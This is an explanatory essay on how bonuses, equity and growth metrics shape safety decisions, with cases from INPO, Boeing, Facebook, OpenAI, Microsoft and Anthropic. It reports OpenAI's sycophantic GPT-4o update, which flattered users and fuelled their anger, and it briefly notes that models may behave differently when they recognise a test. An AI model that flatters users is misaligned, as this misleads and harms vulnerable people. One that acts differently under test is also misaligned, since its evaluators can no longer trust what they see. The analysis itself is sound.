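About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. Over a couple of weeks, they watch operators at work, inspect equipment and look for weaknesses that no single number would reveal. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives receive their plants' grades and learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The chief executive, who controls the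 maintenance budget, therefore has both reputational and financial reasons to care about the grade.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and its pressure sometimes works slowly. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner's board acted only after the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 for having operators who slept on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote to the board in harsh terms, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

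Reactors have run much more reliably since INPO began. By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and about once in 1990. The regulator was also tightening its rules in those years, so INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. The companies also had a financial reason to improve, because a reactor earns no money while it is shut down. Safety therefore conflicted less with production than it often does.

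Peer reviewers can miss decay in parts of a plant that nobody inspects closely. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. Both the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the regulator had been reviewing the plant for years. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which helps staff speak openly but prevents the public from checking how well the grades predict trouble.

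### Boeing changes its bonuses

Boeing recently tried to give safety and quality more weight than profit, which few companies have done. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Investigators found that workers had put the panel back without four bolts that should have held it. Nobody died, but two earlier crashes of a related model, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, attributes those crashes partly to business pressure that led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new flight control system.

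Financial results had determined 75% of Boeing's annual bonuses. In March 2024, the company announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of the bonus in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results kept their 75% weight in the other divisions. Employees also had to complete safety and quality training to receive any bonus, which is an easy gate to pass. In the two-task example, a 60% weight would be more than enough to get employees to do some safety work. However, senior executives hold a lot of Boeing shares, whose value still depends on deliveries and profits.

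There are signs of improvement. After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42 after satisfactory inspections. But in the same period the FAA put more inspectors in the factories, and Boeing replaced its chief executive and slowed production to deal with unfinished work. These changes probably mattered at least as much as the bonuses, and we can't separate their effects using the company's results. About two years is also too short to judge the risk of a fatal crash, for the same reason that one clean year is too short to judge the risk for a fleet of rigs. The bonuses will face a harder test when Boeing is profitable again and a delay for quality would cost executives more.

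### What an AI lab could borrow

The most severe harms that AI labs plan for are rare or have not happened yet, so the arithmetic of the 20 rigs also applies to them. A lab that has never had a catastrophe cannot conclude much from that. It may be able to conclude even less than an operator of 20 rigs could. The rigs have different crews and wells, so a year's work on each adds some separate evidence, but a lab runs copies of the same model for all its customers, and every copy has the same flaws.

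By contrast, everyday harms such as endorsing a user's delusion could be common enough to count precisely, because the invented assistant has tens of millions of users. A lab could then repeat BP's mistake by taking a steady fall in harmful conversations as evidence that it was also controlling the risk of a cyberattack or of losing control of a model. Controlling those risks depends on other safeguards and often on other teams.

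Safeguards at an AI lab can deteriorate unnoticed, as a pipe can. A filter may stop working after an update, or staff may grant temporary exceptions that nobody later withdraws. A lab could start counting overdue repairs and launches that skipped a test now, before anyone is hurt. Which of these counts to reward is a separate question. The lab could also protect employees who report their own mistakes, as aviation does.

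Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that developers must invent safety from scratch. They argue that disasters have come from organisational problems that AI companies share, such as constant rush and a dislike of bad news. The Macondo blowout supports this argument, since the companies involved had suitable policies but did not follow them. Kroll and colleagues also argue that good test scores do not establish that a model is safe, because harm depends on how people and other software use the model.

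Engineering knowledge carries over to AI less well. A refinery can set a pressure limit because engineers know from physics and decades of tests when steel will fail. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for judging whether a model that endorses delusions in 1% of test conversations is safe, or how far that figure will hold for the next model. Unlike a relief valve, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Oil companies could study many past accidents to decide which barriers to monitor, but AI labs have few to study.

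INPO also depended on an unusual market. In 1979 most American nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so their engineers could show a visiting team a plant's weaknesses without helping a rival take customers. AI labs compete for the same users and researchers. A disaster at one lab might well hurt them all, and they could send reviewers to one another, but each would have much more to lose by being candid.

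## How growth measures shaped decisions at Facebook and OpenAI

Competition for users also affects decisions inside a lab, partly because a software company can quickly find out whether a change will attract more users. It can show a new version of its product to some users for a week, show the old version to others, and compare the results, whereas an oil company may wait years to learn whether a new well design was worth the money.

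Engineers call this an A/B test. The company assigns people to the two groups at random, so apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they see. If people with the new version come back more often, and the gap is bigger than chance usually produces, the new version is probably the reason. But an A/B test can compare only what the company counts, and it favours measures that change within a few days.

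### What a week-long test can detect

Suppose the invented lab gives its September version to 100,000 people and the old version to another 100,000. Within a week, 60,000 people in the old group and 61,800 in the new group come back, a rise of 3%. If the versions were identical, the number of people returning would rarely differ by more than about 430 between the groups, so the lab can be confident that the new version increases use.

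Now suppose that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI found this rate in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). If the new version raised the rate by a fifth, the lab would expect about 70 such people in the old group and 84 in the new one. Two identical versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so the lab would have no good reason to blame the new version. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people showing these signs.

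Software records every visit automatically, but the lab would see even this weak signal only if somebody decided what counts as a sign of delusion and searched the conversations for it. Some harm also takes longer than a week to develop, and a user who slowly loses trust in the assistant may not leave for months. When the test ends, the product manager has a precise figure for growth, while the evaluator may have only a few worrying conversations and have to ask for six more weeks.

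### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

A company can choose a metric to protect its users and still harm them. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

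In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned a post one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a post that 300 people liked would earn 300 points, while a post that 20 people liked and 20 others argued about in long comments would earn 620. Facebook arranged each user's News Feed, its main stream of posts, to produce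 as much of this interaction as possible.

The change worked for the business. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

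Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage, because outrage brought comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

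A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A political party's own account of why it became nastier is weak evidence, but Facebook's experiments are stronger. One part of the ranking formula promoted a post if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. When Facebook tested reducing this effect for posts about health and civic matters, less false content spread, and it made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

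In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI. A useful fix would have had trouble meeting that condition because an angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one. A change that prevented angry arguments would therefore lower MSI unless friendlier conversations replaced them.

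Facebook announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had come to believe that the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such topics. He also argued that people will exploit any measure a company optimises, which is why Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. But one of Facebook's data scientists had proposed limiting distant reshares as early as April 2019. The company had the measurements it needed to see the problem, but the people who made them could not launch a fix that reduced engagement too much.

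### A bonus for progress on social issues

When Zuckerberg turned down Stepanov's proposal, Facebook already had a bonus plan meant to give such problems more weight. In February 2019, he had told the company's nearly 36,000 employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on major social issues, such as misinformation and hate speech. The old formula had six factors, including user growth and increased sharing, according to *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019). The new plan had four goals: making progress on social issues, building experiences that improved people's lives, supporting the businesses that relied on Facebook, and communicating better about the company's role in the world.

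Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for judging progress on these goals. "This is going to be our first time figuring this out," he said.

Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020), a document for shareholders, explains how directors scored the first year for executives. The company calculated each bonus by multiplying four numbers:

bonus = earnings × target percentage × individual performance × company performance

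The new goals affected only the company performance percentage. They had no weights or target levels, and a committee of directors had full discretion over the percentage. The committee set it at 110% for each half of 2019 and gave no separate score for social issues, so an outsider cannot tell whether progress on those issues raised or lowered anyone's bonus.

Individual ratings could affect bonuses much more than the company performance score. In the first half of 2019, Schroepfer and the finance chief, David Wehner, had the same earnings and target bonus percentage. Schroepfer received $644,135 and Wehner $402,584, because the committee rated Schroepfer's individual performance at 200% and Wehner's at 125%. If the committee had cut company performance to 100% over poor progress on social issues, Schroepfer would have lost about $58,600. The committee's reasons for his bonus included the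 launch of two virtual reality headsets. Some individual ratings did reflect social concerns. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, earned hers partly for responding to concerns about the platform, along with revenue growth and recruiting.

The plan could not have changed Zuckerberg's own incentives, because he took no bonus. His salary was $1, and his financial interest in the company came from his shares.

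The social goal remained in place, at least formally. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022), published after Facebook renamed itself Meta, lists the same four priorities for 2021, still unweighted, and says directors had approved them again for 2022. The committee set company performance at 110% for the first half of 2021 and 100% for the second, citing privacy, safety and regulatory obligations among many other considerations.

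In 2023, Meta still had a priority to "make progress on societal issues related to our business", again without a weight. Its *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) reports that the committee set company performance at 150% for 2023. The committee considered results across all the priorities, but the achievements it named were new products, growth and engagement across Meta's apps, and a 16% rise in revenue.

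Meta did a good deal of work on social problems in these years. The number of people working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023. The bonus plan may have helped, but Meta was also under pressure from regulators, and its filings don't show how much each contributed. Zuckerberg's decision on reshares is a more direct test of the plan. It came fourteen months after he announced the plan, when social issues were the first of the company's four bonus priorities. Managers who wanted a calmer News Feed could calculate how much it would lower MSI but not how much it would add to their bonuses.

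### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started focusing on user numbers later than Facebook did. Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some researchers wondered why that mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

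OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. The model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI rates the replies using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

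The effect of adding a signal to this mix depends on its weight, as with a measure added to a manager's bonus. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the honest reply if user approval has no weight, but favours the flattering one once approval has more than a third of the total weight.

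OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used. It believes the user feedback and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

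| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly "off" |

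None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had criteria for blocking a launch, but they covered other dangers. It used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test had also been more likely to return to the new version each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version prolonged conversations too much, and staff set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's leaders had to weigh the update's good test results against some testers' doubts. They launched it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

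The release finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained almost at once, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to consider blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception. It also committed to acting on testers' doubts even when A/B results look good. Under this rule, the hypothetical evaluator would no longer need a number as precise as the product manager's. But the rule does not specify how serious a doubt must be before OpenAI acts on it, and a future launch team will still know exactly how many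 users it would lose by waiting.

OpenAI reversed its mistake far faster than Facebook did, partly because the flattery was obvious and many users disliked it. The March version it restored was also too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. It remained the default until GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it in August.

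### Whether people come back

In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cared less about common growth measures, such as time spent or clicks, than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. OpenAI also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because, it said, that showed ChatGPT was useful.

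People may return to ChatGPT because their last visit helped or because they have become dependent on it, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between the two. The count is still a better measure than time spent, because dragging out a conversation does not raise it. A company could tell the two groups apart by asking users some weeks later whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

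In the same week, Turley announced that ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). Platformer later reported that ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, while Google's rival assistant, Gemini, grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to OpenAI's staff. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that OpenAI's leaders had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users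 by then, but the actual figure was 910 million.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told The New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and repeated that it watches return visits as a sign of usefulness. The 5% goal is consistent with the August statement that return visits mattered, but it makes them matter more, because a team with a target and a deadline for daily users has a reason to prefer a version that people return to. In April, people returned most to the version that testers had doubts about.

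### Users who leave and users who stay

OpenAI argued in its August statement that its goals matched those of its users, because people ChatGPT helped would want to keep subscribing. A Facebook employee had made a similar case in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The reaction to the April update supports this view. Users objected to ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though it had done well in the company's own tests.

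The argument works less well for people who do not notice the harm or who value the thing that harms them. In 2024 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. Either way, the people doing worst were the least likely to be counted as lost users.

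Some people also missed the older, more flattering model. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let users choose a friendlier personality. Letting adults choose the tone they like is reasonable, but it means user preference again helps decide how agreeable the assistant is.

Even if harmed users left, the growth figures would barely change. If all of the estimated 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania stopped using ChatGPT, it would lose about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, far too few to notice on a chart with a 5% growth target. Such harm can still hurt the company through lawsuits and bad publicity. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and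 three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, but they got the attention of the company's leaders, which a 0.07% change in usage would not have done.

### Counting wellbeing

Before these cases became public, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of distress. After GPT-5's release, the company's safety team estimated the 0.07% figure from a sample of conversations. It also found that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and more than 90 physicians have helped it write criteria for judging long conversations.

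In October 2025, a team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

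The study with MIT gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not introduce the reminders until August 2025, about five months after the study appeared and after reports of severe harm. The doubts may have been fair, but a break reminder takes little effort to test, and nobody had a target that depended on testing it.

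A lab with hundreds of millions of users could include wellbeing in its A/B tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in signs of psychosis or mania, which 0.07% of users show, it would need about 620,000 people in each group, roughly six times as many as in the invented lab's test. Its software would also have to recognise these signs reliably, and the test would have to run long enough for the harm to appear. If the new version did raise the rate by a fifth, about 87 more people would show these signs during the trial than if they had kept the old version. A lab would therefore want to test on simulated users first, and stop the trial early if the two groups' rates began to diverge.

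## What executives and staff at AI companies are paid for

A lab needs a senior person's approval to stop a trial that is bringing users back, and senior people at technology companies earn most of their money from shares. Microsoft, which must publish how it pays its top executives because it is a listed company, promised in 2024 to base part of their pay on security, meaning the protection of its systems and customers' data from intruders. This overlaps with AI safety, but a company can protect its systems and data well and still release an assistant that encourages delusions.

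### Microsoft after the 2023 break-in

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

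In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a committee of Congress that a third of the individual part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on security from the financial year starting in July. The directors who set pay would also hear from an outside reviewer, and every employee would have to discuss security in regular appraisals.

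Before the new formula applied, Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* shows that he received $5.2 million, about 69% of his target, while Smith and the finance chief, Amy Hood, each received about 146% of theirs. At their rate, his bonus would have been nearly $11 million, so the request probably cost him more than $5 million. His total reported pay still rose by 63% that year, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, because the reported value of his share awards rose by $32 million.

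### How much the security score was worth

A third of the individual part of a bonus is much less than a third of the bonus. For the year to June 2025, 70% of Nadella's bonus depended on revenue and operating income. The other 30% covered three categories that the directors judged for themselves, each with a weight of 10%: security, culture, and a combined category for products, customers and stakeholders. His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, and the formula was

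bonus = $7.5 million × (0.7 × financial score + 0.1 × security score + 0.1 × product score + 0.1 × culture score).

The scores were 117%, 140%, 160% and 155%, which made Nadella's bonus 127.4% of the $7.5 million target, or $9,555,000. Security had a 10% weight and a score of 140%, so it contributed $1,050,000. That was 11% of the bonus and 1.1% of his reported pay of $96.5 million. Even a third of the bonus would have been only $3.2 million, or 3.3% of his pay.

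The $96.5 million includes an accounting estimate of his share awards that is well above their target value. Measured against target pay of $60 million, security looks only slightly larger:

| What the pay depends on | Target amount | Share of target pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Bonus: revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.8% |
| Bonus: security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
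| Bonus: products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Bonus: culture | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Shares: growth of Azure and other cloud services | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
| Shares: growth of other business cloud revenue | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
| Shares: growth of consumer services revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |
| Shares: growth of Xbox content revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |

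Ten times as much of Nadella's target pay therefore depended on sales of Xbox games and subscriptions as on security. The share amounts apply the 2025 weights to a full $50 million award, but each award runs for three years, and Microsoft can change the measures every year. Two years earlier, a fifth of the calculation had depended on growth in monthly use of Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service.

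Even if the directors had given Nadella zero for security, strong results elsewhere would still have brought his bonus to $8.5 million, which is above target. The highest possible security score, 200%, would have paid him another $1.5 million.

He could have earned about the same amount from slightly faster growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Azure and related services grew by 34.58% against a target of 36.76%, which cut the payout on that measure to 85.52%. Each percentage point of growth was therefore worth 6.6 points of payout. The year's results counted towards parts of three overlapping share awards, about 154,500 shares in all, and Azure had a weight of 35%. One more point of growth would have brought him about 3,600 more shares, worth $1.5 million at about $417 each, the price Microsoft used to set the size of his 2025 award.

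Microsoft also adjusts each award for how its shares perform against the S&P 500. Their performance over the three years to June 2025 earned the highest multiplier, 150%. That added roughly 103,000 shares to Nadella's 2023 award. At the same price, those extra shares were worth about $43 million, some forty times what he received for security.

A larger share of the other top executives' bonuses depended on security. The directors' judgment determined half of each bonus, so if the three categories counted equally, security determined a sixth. Hood's target bonus was $2.5 million, and her average score across the categories was 157%. If she also scored 157% for security, that category earned her about $650,000, or 2.2% of her total pay.

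The board made room for security by merging two other non-financial categories. It kept the 70% weight on financial results, and Nadella's target share award stayed at $50 million. In terms of the two-task example, Microsoft raised the reward for safety slightly without lowering the reward for growth, unlike many of the boards that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

### How the directors judged security

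Microsoft published the revenue needed for the minimum payout ($273.2 billion), the target ($290.6 billion) and the maximum payout ($306.6 billion), along with its actual revenue ($289.2 billion). It published no such numbers for security. The directors explained the 140% score with a list of achievements, including work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers on a company-wide security programme, help for more than 700 rural hospitals, and cooperation with governments on new threats.

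Most of these describe effort, so a shareholder can't tell from them whether Microsoft's systems were harder to break into in June 2025 than a year before. Judging effort has some merit, since the number of serious break-ins depends partly on luck and on how hard attackers try. But 34,000 engineers could be too few or badly directed, and the directors did not say what would have earned 100% or 60%.

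Some achievements counted more than once. The directors cited a new programme of cooperation with European governments under both security and culture. They also cited 15% revenue growth under products, although revenue already counted in the financial score and revenue growth determined all the performance measures for the share awards.

The filing's explanation of the security score also does not mention an outside reviewer. It lists two other sources the directors considered in judging Nadella: Microsoft senior executives' views of his leadership, and his own evaluation of his and the company's performance. Security was the lowest of his three scores, which suggests that the directors did not automatically give him the same high mark for everything. But 140% is generous for a goal without a published target, which fits WTW's finding about goals judged qualitatively.

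Microsoft has since reported progress in all six areas of its security programme. But in July 2025, weeks after the bonus year ended, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, that Microsoft's first repair had not fully fixed. A single attack or a single quiet year is weak evidence about the company's overall security. The effect of the bonuses is even harder to judge, because Microsoft changed them while it was also moving thousands of engineers to security work and answering public criticism from the government.

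The appraisal rule may affect ordinary decisions more than the executives' bonuses do. A product manager, not Nadella, decides whether a team spends two weeks repairing a login system, and under the new rule the product manager's own boss will ask about it. The managers who read employees' answers decide how much a good one counts, and the rule could still become a formality if employees learn that any plausible paragraph about security will do.

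Nadella's pay fell the following year, apparently because of lower Xbox revenue. *Microsoft nominates Stripe's Collison to its board and trims Nadella's pay* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 proxy statement put his package at $90.6 million, about 6% lower, and that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his bonus. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that every other division met or beat its targets. A drop in games revenue can lower a chief executive's pay without anyone having to argue for the cut, because the target is a number and the result is public.

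### AI in Microsoft's bonus decisions

In their reasons, the directors treated AI mainly as a product. Under products, customers and stakeholders, Microsoft credited Nadella with more than 100 million monthly users of its Copilot assistants and more than 70,000 customers for its service for building AI applications. Under culture, alongside recycling and clean water, the directors praised his work on "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". Diffusion means getting more people to use AI, so even this item partly rewarded growth.

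A security bonus is also easier for a company to adopt than an AI safety bonus would be. Microsoft sells security products to nearly 1.5 million customers, and businesses that don't trust its cloud can move to a competitor's. The invented lab's evaluator has a weaker commercial argument, because most of the lab's users would never notice the six weeks of work she wants. Microsoft's experience shows that a large technology company can tie executive pay to a safety-related goal within months of a public failure. But Microsoft did so only after an embarrassing break-in, and the goal determined about 1% of the chief executive's pay.

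### Anthropic's shares and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a Nasdaq listing, links the company's public-benefit duty and its trust to a commitment to AI safety. The duty and the trust affect who can overrule an executive, but not what the executive gains when the share price rises, and Dario Amodei is paid mostly in stock.

Private technology companies commonly grant shares that employees fully own only after they have stayed for a set period and the company has listed its shares or been sold. These awards have no growth target, but they give everyone who holds them a financial reason to want a listing. If a dangerous test result delayed a model and investors then wanted to postpone the listing, those employees would wait longer for their money.

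Anthropic's seven founders have also reduced their personal stake. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If a founder owns $1 billion in shares and the price rises by 10%, she gains $100 million but keeps only $20 million. The pledge would cut her financial interest in growth by four fifths if she didn't care what happened to the donated money, but not at all if she valued a dollar given to a good cause as much as a dollar of her own.

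People who promise to give away most of their money probably do care where it goes, so the pledge is better evidence of the founders' motives than evidence that their incentives are weaker. It could give a founder a respectable reason to want a higher valuation, since a more valuable company would pay for more vaccines or safety research. If the money goes to groups that study AI risk, their budgets will also rise and fall with the value of a company they may need to criticise.

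The founders could give the shares away and still control Anthropic with much less of their own money in it, because a separate share with no economic rights will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

### Chief executives with and without shares

OpenAI is a partial test of how much equity matters, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had none for years. He told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no shares in the company. OpenAI still launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and six months later its staff had a target of increasing daily users by 5%. Competition, ambition and the need to raise money can evidently push a company towards growth even when its leader has no equity.

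Many of Altman's employees did own shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Sales like this let staff at a private company turn a higher valuation into cash without waiting for a stock market listing.

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the performance shares that chief executive Sundar Pichai received in 2022 depended on how its shareholder return compared with that of other S&P 100 companies. Several of his senior colleagues could earn a bonus of up to $2 million that year for work on social and environmental goals, but this bonus was small compared with their share awards. Mark Zuckerberg's rewards at Meta come from the shares he already owns.

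### Researchers who have to judge risk

Equity also affects lower-ranking employees, including those who decide whether a model is dangerous. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and lose the unvested part if they leave. Microsoft gives its executives a quarter of one kind of stock award after about a year and another eighth every six months after that. A researcher at the invented lab with $2 million in shares on the same schedule would own $750,000 of them after eighteen months. If she resigned then, she would lose the other $1.25 million.

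Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his shares vested. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believed this, but not that he was right. His resignation doesn't show how many colleagues shared his view and stayed, perhaps partly for the money or because they thought they could do more good inside.

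In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone can discourage criticism.

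Most of the financial pressure on staff is subtle. An evaluator who finds a problem has little to gain from hiding it, because her report alone seldom moves the share price. If it delayed a launch and the delay lowered the lab's valuation by half a percent, an evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $10,000. She might lose more by annoying the colleagues who decide on her promotion. But many risk judgments are close calls, such as whether twelve worrying conversations are a pattern, and someone whose savings depend on the company has a reason to hope they are not. Even if she is honest, that hope can affect how many more conversations she reads before deciding.

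Equity may also change who is left to judge. If the most worried researchers resign and their less worried colleagues stay to collect their shares, the lab's staff become less worried on average even though nobody has changed their mind. A lab could reduce this effect by paying its evaluators in cash or by letting unvested shares continue to vest after a resignation, but it would lose one of its main ways of keeping good staff.

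### When shares make people careful

Boards often defend paying executives in equity because shareholders also lose money when a company causes a disaster. Microsoft requires Nadella to hold shares worth at least fifteen times his salary, or $37.5 million, and argues that a stake this large discourages excessive short-term risks. It also forbids executives from hedging, which would let them keep their shares while passing the risk of a price drop to someone else.

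Suppose the invented lab's chief executive owns $60 million in shares. Launching a new model early would raise the share price by 2% but add some risk of a disaster that halves it. If the added risk is 1%, the expected loss is 0.5%, and launching early leaves him about $900,000 better off on average. If the added risk is 5%, the expected loss is 2.5%, and he is better off waiting. His shares give him a financial reason to wait once the risk is large enough and he knows about it.

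They work less well if he holds stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price equals today's share price, he gains from any rise but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one. Microsoft says it avoids options partly because of this asymmetry.

Owning shares also does little to protect against a danger that executives fail to see. BP's senior managers owned shares in the company, which lost about half their value in the two months after the Macondo blowout. The managers therefore had good financial reasons to prevent the disaster, but they were watching the injury rate.

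The argument is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the invented lab is worth $300 billion, so the 2% gain from launching early is worth $6 billion. Launching early also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause other people $2 trillion of damage. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion. Their expected net gain is therefore at least $3 billion, while everyone else bears an expected loss of $20 billion, less whatever compensation the lab could pay.

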